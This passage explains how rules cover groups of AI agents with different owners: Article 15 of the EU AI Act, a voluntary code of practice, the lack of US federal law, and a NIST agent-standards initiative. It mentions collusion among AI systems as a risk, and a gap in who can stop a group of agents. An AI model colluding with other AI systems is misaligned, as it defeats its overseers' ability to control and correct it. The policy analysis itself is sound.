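The Act contains little about groups of agents with different owners. Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors, including errors from its interaction with other systems. A voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable general-purpose models treats collusion and failed coordination with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. Under these provisions, each provider should consider other agents, but no one is made responsible for the group as a whole.

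The United States has no comparable federal law. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate advanced AI, but none has become law.

Technical standards may cover networks of agents with different owners sooner. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, whose priorities include identity, authorisation and security. Common identity standards would help companies find out whose agent they were dealing with, but would not establish who had the authority to stop a group of agents with many different owners.
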